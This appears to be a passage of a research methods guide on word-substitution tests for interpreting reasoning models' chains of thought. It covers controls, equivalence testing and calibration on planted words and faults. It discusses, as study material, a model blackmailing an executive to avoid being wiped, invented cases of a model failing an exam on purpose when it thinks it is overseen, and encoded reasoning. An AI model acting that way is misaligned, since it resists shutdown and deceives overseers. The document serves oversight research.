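In the largest study of recovery, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They cut each model's own chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven edits. The model then continued from each edited chain eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five answers were right.

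Most models recovered nearly every time from most of the edits. Edits near the start did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. These recovery rates are probably higher than they would be on harder problems, because the team used only problems that every model had already solved.

The edits had very different effects on how long the models kept reasoning. The table shows the median change in length across the nine models, compared with the original chain and excluding the inserted text.

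| Edit | Median change in length |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step written by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase the whole chain so far | −37% |
| Insert random characters into a step | +18% |
| Replace a step with text from Wikipedia | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace a step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% |

Individual models varied widely around the medians. After the Wikipedia text, one model's reasoning grew by 53% and another's by 665%. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's reasoning grew to more than four times its original length after every edit, including the harmless ones, so something other than recovery probably contributed to the increase.

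Models often expressed doubt just after an edit. When a paragraph about slavery and the US Constitution interrupted a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote, "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War", and went back to the problem. It also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then decided the step was right. So a model may react to text because it is unfamiliar, even if nothing is wrong with it. This matters for word swaps because the replacement is often an acceptable word that the model wouldn't have chosen.

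Von Recum and colleagues measured doubt by having a language model classify the 20 sentences after each edit. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences, so a researcher looking for this kind of reaction has to check the text right after the swap.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only about 7% of the sentences in the paraphrased text expressed doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in about 8% of their own sentences. Of the seven edits, paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, although the team checked 100 paraphrases by hand to confirm that they kept the meaning. Seven of the nine models also reasoned for 22% to 62% less time.

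Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover and that paraphrasing does harm by removing it. This is plausible, and doubt was slightly more common in runs that ended with the right answer. But a paraphrase by another model changes far more than the number of doubtful sentences. They tested doubt more directly by adding "Wait" right after an edit. On the logic problems, this helped a lot when the edit began unrelated reasoning, raising the share of robust cases by 20.5 percentage points for the earliest edits. For the other six kinds of edit, the average gain was at most about 3 points. So a prompt to doubt seems most useful when the model would otherwise follow unrelated reasoning, and the models mostly don't need one for smaller errors.

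The paraphrase result is a reason for caution about synonym swaps, which assume that a model's behaviour stays the same if the meaning does. Changing one word is a far smaller edit than rewriting all the text so far, and may not have the same effect. But a researcher who also edits the surrounding sentence to make the new word fit is moving towards a paraphrase, and may remove a "hmm" or a "maybe" that affects what the model does next.

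### Removing an idea until it stays away

When a model keeps restoring an idea, one solution is to keep removing it. Macar and colleagues do this in their blackmail scenario. Their procedure for a sentence S is:

1. Cut the chain just before S and have the model write on.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to S.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, cut the chain there and have the model write on again.
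4. Stop when the idea no longer comes back, or after a set number of attempts.

The number of rounds that the idea survives is its resilience. To measure its effect, they then use only the runs in which the idea is absent from S's position to the end:

importance(S) = D[p(outcome | idea absent throughout) ‖ p(outcome | S present)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To compute it, one takes each possible outcome, multiplies its probability in the first distribution by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, and adds up the results:

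D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a))

It is zero when the distributions are identical. Here the outcomes are six kinds of response, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. They lasted only about one to four rounds, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, if the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, a fall in the blackmail rate from 60% to 57% would give a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences that stated a plan, such as sending the executive an email threatening to expose his affair, had clearly higher importance.

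The simpler method, which removes a sentence once and ignores whether the idea returns, missed this difference and gave all the categories of sentence about the same importance. The model can write a removed plan again two sentences later, so removing it once understates how much the plan matters.

The low score for self-preservation is harder to interpret. Macar and colleagues think these statements are mostly rationalisations, but don't regard the result as definitive. The emails about the planned wipe stay in the prompt each time the researcher removes "My primary goal is survival". The threat could therefore still be driving the blackmail even if that sentence adds nothing, which would be a case of redundant context.

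To test a coined word such as "watchers", the researcher would replace it, let the model continue, and look for any new reference to the overseers, such as "graders" or "they might check". The researcher would then cut the text at that point and have the model continue again. It also helps to count how often the same idea appears in similar passages that never mentioned watchers. o3 uses some of its odd words so often that they would probably reappear anyway, so a high resilience score would be weak evidence about their meaning.

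### Controls for repair

The simplest control is to score the first few words after the swap as well as the final outcome. In the exam example, a judge who doesn't know which version is which could read the 50 tokens after the swap and decide whether the model is treating the readers of its work as overseers.

| Next few words | Final outcome | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Inert word, redundant context or internal repair |
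| Different | Same | Written repair, or a word with only a local effect |
| Different | Different | The word matters, or the edit disturbed the model |
| Same | Different | A small effect that builds up, or chance |

To tell the explanations in the second row apart, the researcher can search the whole continuation for the old word or its meaning. A text search will find "watchers", but a person or another model has to look for phrases like "whoever marks this". Counting expressions of doubt about the replacement separately is also useful, because they show the model reacted to the edit even if it never restored the old meaning.

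Throwing out the repaired continuations and analysing only the rest can mislead. Suppose the model fails on purpose 60% of the time with "watchers". After the swap to "visitors", 60 of 100 continuations bring the overseers back, and 36 of those 60 end in deliberate failure, as do 12 of the other 40.

| Continuations after the swap | Deliberate failure | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
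| All 100 | 48% | −12 points |
| The 60 that restore the overseers | 60% | 0 |
| The 40 that don't | 30% | −30 points |

The 30-point drop may overstate the word's effect without repair. The model may already have been heading towards an honest answer in those 40 runs and left out the overseers for that reason. The 12-point drop is a fair estimate of the swap's total effect, including repair. The researcher should report both figures and the share of continuations that the model repaired.

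The length of the reasoning can reveal repair that a search misses. If the outcome stays the same but the model writes much more before reaching it, the swap probably made it do extra work. A few very long continuations can dominate an average, so medians are safer. The length should be compared with that after a sham swap, since any odd edit may lengthen the reasoning. For example, a 25% rise after "visitors" means little if an equally odd edit elsewhere in the sentence causes a 20% rise. A normal length doesn't rule out a reaction, because in von Recum and colleagues' experiments a correct step from another model could make a model stop and check while adding only a few per cent to its reasoning.

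Internal repair leaves no trace in the text, so none of these measures will reliably detect it. With an open-weight model, the researcher can use Kang and colleagues' method and force the attention patterns of unedited runs onto the edited passage. The patterns have to line up position by position, which is easy with sums in a fixed format and much harder with free text. Here too, the researcher needs the control with patterns from edited runs to tell whether the model has stopped repairing the swap or has stopped working properly.

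## Reading the result: controls and two worked cases

Each control covers only part of the problem. A sham swap can't reveal that the context already supplied the word's meaning, and a panel of replacements can't reveal that the model repaired the edit. Running all the controls on the same passages makes the results directly comparable, and the pattern across them usually points to one explanation.

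### The combined design

Before running anything, the researcher should write down the outcome, the way the passages will be grouped and the smallest effect that would matter. The full test then has these parts:

| Part | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Fresh continuations of the original text | Give the baseline rate |
| Mask-and-guess sorting | Separates passages where the context gives the word away |
| Panel of contrasting words | Averages out the associations of any one replacement |
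| Panel of synonyms | Checks the guess about the word's meaning |
| Sham swaps | Measure the disturbance that editing causes |
| The same letters in different tokens | Measures the effect of tokenization |
| Repeated removal of the idea | Shows whether the model writes the idea back |

These comparisons need only five runs per passage: the original, a version with a contrasting word, one with a synonym, one with a sham swap, and one with the tested word split differently. For 400 passages, that makes 2,000 continuations. Each passage gets one random word from each panel, so using many replacement words adds no runs. Repeated removal takes more runs, but it is needed mainly when the swap seems to have no effect.

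Running each passage once gives a good estimate of the average effect over many passages. It can't show which individual passages depend on the word, because chance largely determines a single continuation. The passages therefore have to be grouped first. A researcher with only a few passages should run each one many times and limit the conclusion to those passages.

It also helps to test both whether the word is necessary for the outcome, by removing it, and whether it is sufficient, by inserting it where it was absent. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply these ideas to whole steps of reasoning. To test whether a step is necessary, they replace it, have a model rewrite everything after it, and check how often the reasoning still holds up. The new step must differ in meaning from the old one, so that the model can't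 simply restore it. When they dropped the unnecessary steps from a language model's solutions to school maths problems, the average solution shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

A coined word may resemble one of those dropped steps. Suppose inserting "watchers" into similar passages makes the model fail its exam on purpose more often, but removing the word elsewhere doesn't make deliberate failure less common. Then the word can influence the model, but something else was having the same effect. Inserted words can be as unnatural as swapped ones, so the insertion needs a sham version too.

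### Why a non-significant difference proves little

Suppose the swap lowers the rate of deliberate failure, with a p-value of 0.09. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. At 0.09, the data would not be very surprising if the word had no effect. They might be equally unsurprising if the word had a large effect, because small tests give noisy results.

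Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based this claim only on a non-significant result.

No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is probably too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin m in advance and carries out two one-sided tests. One asks whether the effect is reliably above −m, and the other whether it is reliably below m:

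z₁ = (d + m) / SE  and  z₂ = (d − m) / SE

Here d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. If z₁ is at least 1.645 and z₂ is at most −1.645, the researcher can reject effects as large as the margin in either direction. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests has a 5% error rate.

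Lakens gives an example from psychology. A study had reported that people who had seen organic food made much harsher moral judgements. In a replication, judgements on a seven-point scale averaged 5.25 without organic food and 5.22 with it. The difference was not significant, but that alone is weak evidence of no effect. Both one-sided tests were significant with a margin of 0.384 points, so the replication could also reject effects of that size or larger.

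Combining an equivalence test with an ordinary one gives four possible results:

| | 90% interval inside the margin | 90% interval crosses the margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Significantly different from zero** | A real effect, but too small to matter | A real effect that may be large enough to matter |
| **Not significantly different from zero** | Practically no effect | Undetermined |

People who read a non-significant result as "the word is inert" are treating the bottom right cell as if it were the bottom left.

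Researchers have to choose the margin by judging how large an effect matters, which they can't work out from statistics alone. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives a medical example in which researchers treat 9 mm on a 100 mm pain scale as the smallest difference that matters, because patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" after a change of that size. Someone monitoring a model could ask how large a change in deliberate failure would alter a decision about it. If nobody can say, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably test for. This makes the margin very wide in a small study, so the researcher should always report the margin with the conclusion.

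Narrower equivalence margins require more continuations. For a failure rate of 60% and a true effect of zero, Lakens's formula gives about 410 continuations of each version for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 10 percentage points, and about 1,640 for a margin of 5 points. With only 200 of each version, a word with no effect would pass the 10-point test about 31% of the time.

An equivalence test accounts only for chance. Lakens warns that a confound can also produce a result close to zero. If the word can already be inferred from the context, sampling more continuations will eventually establish equivalence, giving the researcher a very precise but false finding of no effect.

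### From the pattern to the explanation

The table covers cases where the original word was in place when the model wrote the passage. "No change" means the result passed an equivalence test.

| Pattern of results | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Contrasting words change the outcome, but synonyms and shams don't | The word matters, with roughly the suspected meaning |
| Contrasting words and synonyms both change it, but shams don't | The word matters, but the guess about its meaning is wrong |
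| Contrasting words, synonyms and shams all change it about equally | The editing disturbed the model |
| One replacement changes it and the rest of the panel doesn't | That replacement brought in associations or was unusually disruptive |
| Splitting the original word differently changes it as much as the swap | Tokenization, or an apparent misspelling |
| The swap changes it only where the word is hard to guess | The word matters, and redundant context hides this elsewhere |
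| The next few words change, the idea returns and the outcome stays the same | The model repaired the swap in writing |
| No change where the word is hard to guess, and no sign of repair | The word is probably inert for this outcome |
| No significant change, but the equivalence test fails | Undetermined |

More than one row may apply, since a swap can remove a meaning and disturb the model at the same time. The synonym rows are less certain than the others, because a synonym for a coined word is a guess.

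### Case A: an invented false null

In this invented case, a researcher has 200 passages in which a model used "watchers" while reasoning about an exam. The researcher runs each passage once as written and once with a contrasting word. The model fails on purpose in 120 of the original runs (60%) and in 103 of the edited runs (51.5%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.515 × 0.485 / 200) = 0.049

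or 4.9 points. The drop of 8.5 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.09. A hasty reader would say that "watchers" had no effect.

The researcher had chosen a margin of 10 points. The 90% interval runs from a drop of 0.4 points to a drop of 16.6, which crosses the margin, so the result is undetermined. Before the test, the researcher had also sorted the passages with the mask-and-guess control. In 150 of them the model usually guessed a word for people checking the exam, and in the other 50 it didn't. The same data look very different once they are split this way:

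| Comparison | Passages | Rates | Change (points) | Standard error | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and swap, all passages | 200 | 60% → 51.5% | −8.5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Original and swap, word easy to guess | 150 | 60% → 58.7% | −1.3 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Original and swap, word hard to guess | 50 | 60% → 30% | −30 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| Original and sham, word hard to guess | 50 | 60% → 56% | −4 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
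| Sham and swap, word hard to guess | 50 | 56% → 30% | −26 | 9.6 | 2.7 |

The average of 8.5 points comes almost entirely from a quarter of the passages. In those passages, the model still failed on purpose 56% of the time after the sham swap. Comparing the sham swap with the real one gives an estimated drop of 26 points due to the word itself, with a 95% interval from about 7 to 45. The word clearly mattered, but the size of its effect is very uncertain.

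A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in another don't prove that the groups differ, so the researcher has to test the difference directly. The drops differ by 28.7 points, with a standard error of 11.1, so z is about 2.6. This supports the idea that redundant context was hiding the effect.

This interpretation depends heavily on having grouped the passages before seeing the outcomes. Someone who sorted them in 20 different ways afterward would often find a group with an impressive drop. The calculation treats all the runs as independent, although each passage appears in both versions. A paired analysis would usually give somewhat smaller standard errors.

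To check that "watchers" means overseers, the researcher would still have to put synonyms such as "graders" into the 50 passages.

### Case B: an invented false positive

Here the tested word is "illusions", also in an invented set of 200 passages. The researcher has already checked that the model can't guess the word from the context. Replacing it with "palimpsests", a rare word, lowers the rate of deliberate failure from 60% to 42%. With one run of each version per passage, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points and z is about 3.7. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than one in a thousand tests, but the result doesn't establish that "illusions" has a hidden meaning.

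The researcher then adds two controls. The sham swap leaves "illusions" in place and replaces another word in the sentence with an equally rare synonym that has the same number of tokens. The panel is a set of ten contrasting words that fit the grammar and are about as common as "illusions". The researcher tests each of them once in every passage.

| Comparison | Rates | Change (points) | Standard error | Size of z |
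|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and "palimpsests" | 60% → 42% | −18 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Original and sham | 60% → 43% | −17 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Sham and "palimpsests" | 43% → 42% | −1 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| Original and average of the panel | 60% → 59% | −1 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

The sham control reproduces nearly the whole effect even though "illusions" is still in the text, so the effect can't come from losing that word. The most likely cause is the rare word.

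The panel's standard error is smaller because it includes 2,000 edited runs, but 3.6 points is too optimistic. It leaves out the variation between replacement words. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error rises to

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 2,000 + 0.08² / 10) = 0.044

and the 90% interval runs from a drop of 8.3 points to a rise of 6.3. That still lies within a 10-point margin, so the researcher can reject an average effect of 10 points or more.

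An average near zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions. The researcher should look at the ten rates separately and compare their spread with the roughly 3.5 points that chance would produce. If the spread is no larger than that, and the text just after the swap shows no sign of repair, "illusions" probably doesn't affect deliberate failure in these passages, though it might still affect something else, such as how long the model reasons.

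### Testing the test on planted words

Nobody has an answer key for o3's vocabulary, so even a careful result can't be checked. But researchers can calibrate the whole procedure on words whose meaning they already know. A researcher plants some words that have a definite meaning for a model and some that have none, hides which is which from whoever runs the test, and counts the mistakes.

Suppose the test detects 80% of the meaningful planted words and wrongly flags 10% of the inert ones. If 30 of 100 coined words are meaningful, the test will flag 24 of them along with 7 of the 70 inert words, so about 77% of the flagged words will be meaningful. Of the 69 words it doesn't flag, 6 will be meaningful, or about 9%. These numbers are invented, and a small calibration won't give precise estimates of the real rates. Detecting 16 of 20 planted words, for example, is consistent with a true detection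 rate from about 58% to 92%.

Neologism learning is one way to plant a word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. In one experiment, the training examples were questions followed by "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~", and each example answer was one sentence long. The model normally answered such questions in about 43 sentences. With the new word in the request, its answers were almost as short as the training examples.

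The researchers then asked the model for ten synonyms of the word. It falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. According to Hewitt's blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the team at first thought this was a wrong answer. But when they asked for "a lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened replies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

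Hewitt and colleagues call replacing the word with the synonym "plug-in evaluation". It is a word-substitution test in which the original meaning is known, and they ran it on many of the model's suggestions. The scores below show what share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each synonym closed.

| What the new word was trained to produce | Synonym the model suggested | Gap closed |
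|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | statement | 86% |
| One-sentence answers | text | 60% |
| One-sentence answers | declaration | 51% |
| One-sentence answers | record | 0% |
| Long answers | lengthy | 13% |
| Long answers | detailed | −6% |
| Flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | tiny | 24% |

By the same measure, "lack" closes about 65% of the gap. A researcher who happened to choose "record" would have concluded that the new word and its synonym had nothing in common, and one who chose "statement" that they meant nearly the same thing. "Detailed" is a sensible English synonym for a word that produces long answers, but it failed completely.

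So two words can produce the same behaviour without sharing a public meaning, one that ordinary speakers would recognise. No English speaker uses "lack" to mean "in one sentence". If replacing "watchers" with "overseers" leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, the two words are interchangeable for that model, in those passages and on that outcome. This is good evidence about how "watchers" affects the model's behaviour, but the model might treat both words in a way that neither dictionary entry describes.

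The model might also have replied briefly to "Give me a lack answer" simply because the request is odd. The result for "record" counts against this, because "a record answer" is odd too and left the length at 42.8 sentences. But "text" shortened the answers a great deal, so a panel of unrelated nouns would have made the case stronger. "Lack" also suggests that something is missing, which a model could reasonably treat as a request to leave things out.

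Longer descriptions did better than single synonyms. Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the model's answers to a 12-question survey into an instruction for each word, and these instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 25% for the first synonym. But the survey answers sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. For a word trained to make the model say "like" a lot, Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini may simply have based its instruction on the "likes" in the answers.

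A larger experiment gives more reason to be careful with a model's own definitions. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) added new tokens to three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, as part of a method for containing unwanted behaviour. They trained one token on pairs of answers about extreme sports, with one reckless and one safe answer in each pair. The models could use this token to tell reckless answers from safe ones with at least 93% accuracy. But when asked 90 times what the token meant, Gemma most often answered "understand" and "lied", and OLMo most often answered "entity" and "object". Only Qwen came close, with a few answers like "risky" and "careless", but its most common answer was "imbalance".

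Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, Africa and Holmes also trained the models to write the new token. This matters for calibration because a word-substitution test normally edits words the model wrote.

One of their control tokens was a copy of the model's representation of "thing" and had no training on reckless answers. Africa and Holmes then fine-tuned the model on reckless advice with this token as the label, training a small set of added weights and leaving the token itself unchanged. Afterwards the token raised the danger of Qwen's answers by 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary word "thing" raised it by 0.47. The two had almost the same effect, although "thing" has nothing to do with recklessness in English. The result also shows that a token planted as inert can acquire an effect in later training, so a researcher has to check that the inert words are still inert when the calibration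 begins.

In these experiments, the training examples define a word by the behaviour it should cause, but "Watchers" seems to refer to something. The method in *Concept Tokens* (2026) may suit such words better. It trains a new token only on definitions of a concept while the rest of the model stays frozen. The paper's test cases include the Eiffel Tower and a fictional "Austral Tower".

### Models with planted faults

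Researchers can also plant a fault in a model's whole way of reasoning. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think with three known faults:

- In post-hoc reasoning, the model already has the answer and writes a justification for it.
- In encoded reasoning, the text carries information in a form that people can't readily follow.
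- In internalised reasoning, the model works out the answer internally while writing about something irrelevant.

They scored each model by editing its chain of thought in three ways and measuring what happened to the probability of its original answer. Necessity compares the answer's probability with and without the chain. Substantivity replaces the chain with an equally long one from an unrelated task. Both use the same formula:

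score = (log p_original − log p_edited) / −(log p_original + log p_edited)

Paraphrasability compares the original chain with a reworded version, and its sign is reversed, so that a loss gives a negative score. The expected pattern identifies the fault:

| Type of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | Near 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
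| Internalised | Positive | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Post-hoc | Near 0 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Liu and colleagues tested this on puzzles about binary strings, calendar dates and islands on a grid, which another small model could rarely solve without written reasoning. Each score generally detected the fault it was designed for, but the paraphrasing signal was clearest early in training and later faded on the island puzzles, and some other scores moved in unexpected directions. It was hard to plant the encoded and internalised faults without making the models less accurate, which may partly explain these inconsistencies.

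The test for post-hoc reasoning was easy. The model's prompt contained the correct answer, both in training and when the researchers removed the chain of thought, so the model could hardly have needed its reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning might be much harder to detect in a model that silently settles on its own answer.

The formula can also mislead because it measures relative changes in log-probability. An edit to the chain that lowers the answer's probability from 99.9% to 99% scores 0.82, while one that lowers it from 60% to 30% scores only 0.40. Anyone adapting these scores to word swaps should also report the raw probabilities.

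Unnatural text is a problem here too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that removing or replacing a chain may push some models further from their training than others and inflate the scores of those models. In von Recum and colleagues' experiments, paraphrasing also lowered accuracy, even though nobody had planted an encoding. A negative paraphrasability score therefore doesn't prove that a model's words carry a hidden message.

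### From planted words to natural ones

A test that works on planted words may still fail on words that arose in ordinary training. The best evidence about this comes from tools that read a model's internal state. Researchers often evaluate these tools on models with planted habits.

Planted habits can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models with planted habits to the same models before that training. The differences in internal state, even on the first few words of unrelated text, often revealed the topic of the training. An AI investigator given these differences identified specific details over 30 times better than one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace.

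The way a habit is planted also strongly affects how easily tools can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools still found the habit far more easily in some models than in others. It was often harder to find when the researchers blended examples of it into the model's normal training, which is closer to how natural habits arise. The other methods had no consistent ranking across habits, tools and model families.

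The bias can also go the other way, because planting a habit may damage the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of these models and found that one tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They recommend checking that a model still has its original knowledge, chats well and reasons in its usual style before using it to judge a tool.

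None of these studies tested word swaps, but similar problems seem likely. Neologism learning avoids most of the damage because it doesn't change the existing weights. However, the planted word is unusually tidy. It is a single token with one meaning, and every training example uses it in that sense. o3's words emerged while training was changing the whole network, and many of them shift meaning from passage to passage. A test will probably detect tidy words more often. If the 80% detection rate in the earlier example were 40% for words that emerged in training, about 22% of the words that the test didn't flag would be meaningful, instead of 9%.

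Researchers can narrow this gap by planting messier words, such as ones that take several tokens, have a different sense in each kind of task, or affect the outcome only slightly. They could also mix the examples into ordinary training data and then check the model for damage.

Ordinary words in the model's own reasoning provide another check. If "graders" plainly refers to the people marking an exam, replacing it where the context doesn't reveal its meaning should change what the model does next. The model learned these words in normal training, so they are less artificial than planted words, but the researcher is less certain of their role. If the test finds no effect for "graders", finding none for "illusions" is little evidence that "illusions" lacks meaning for the model.
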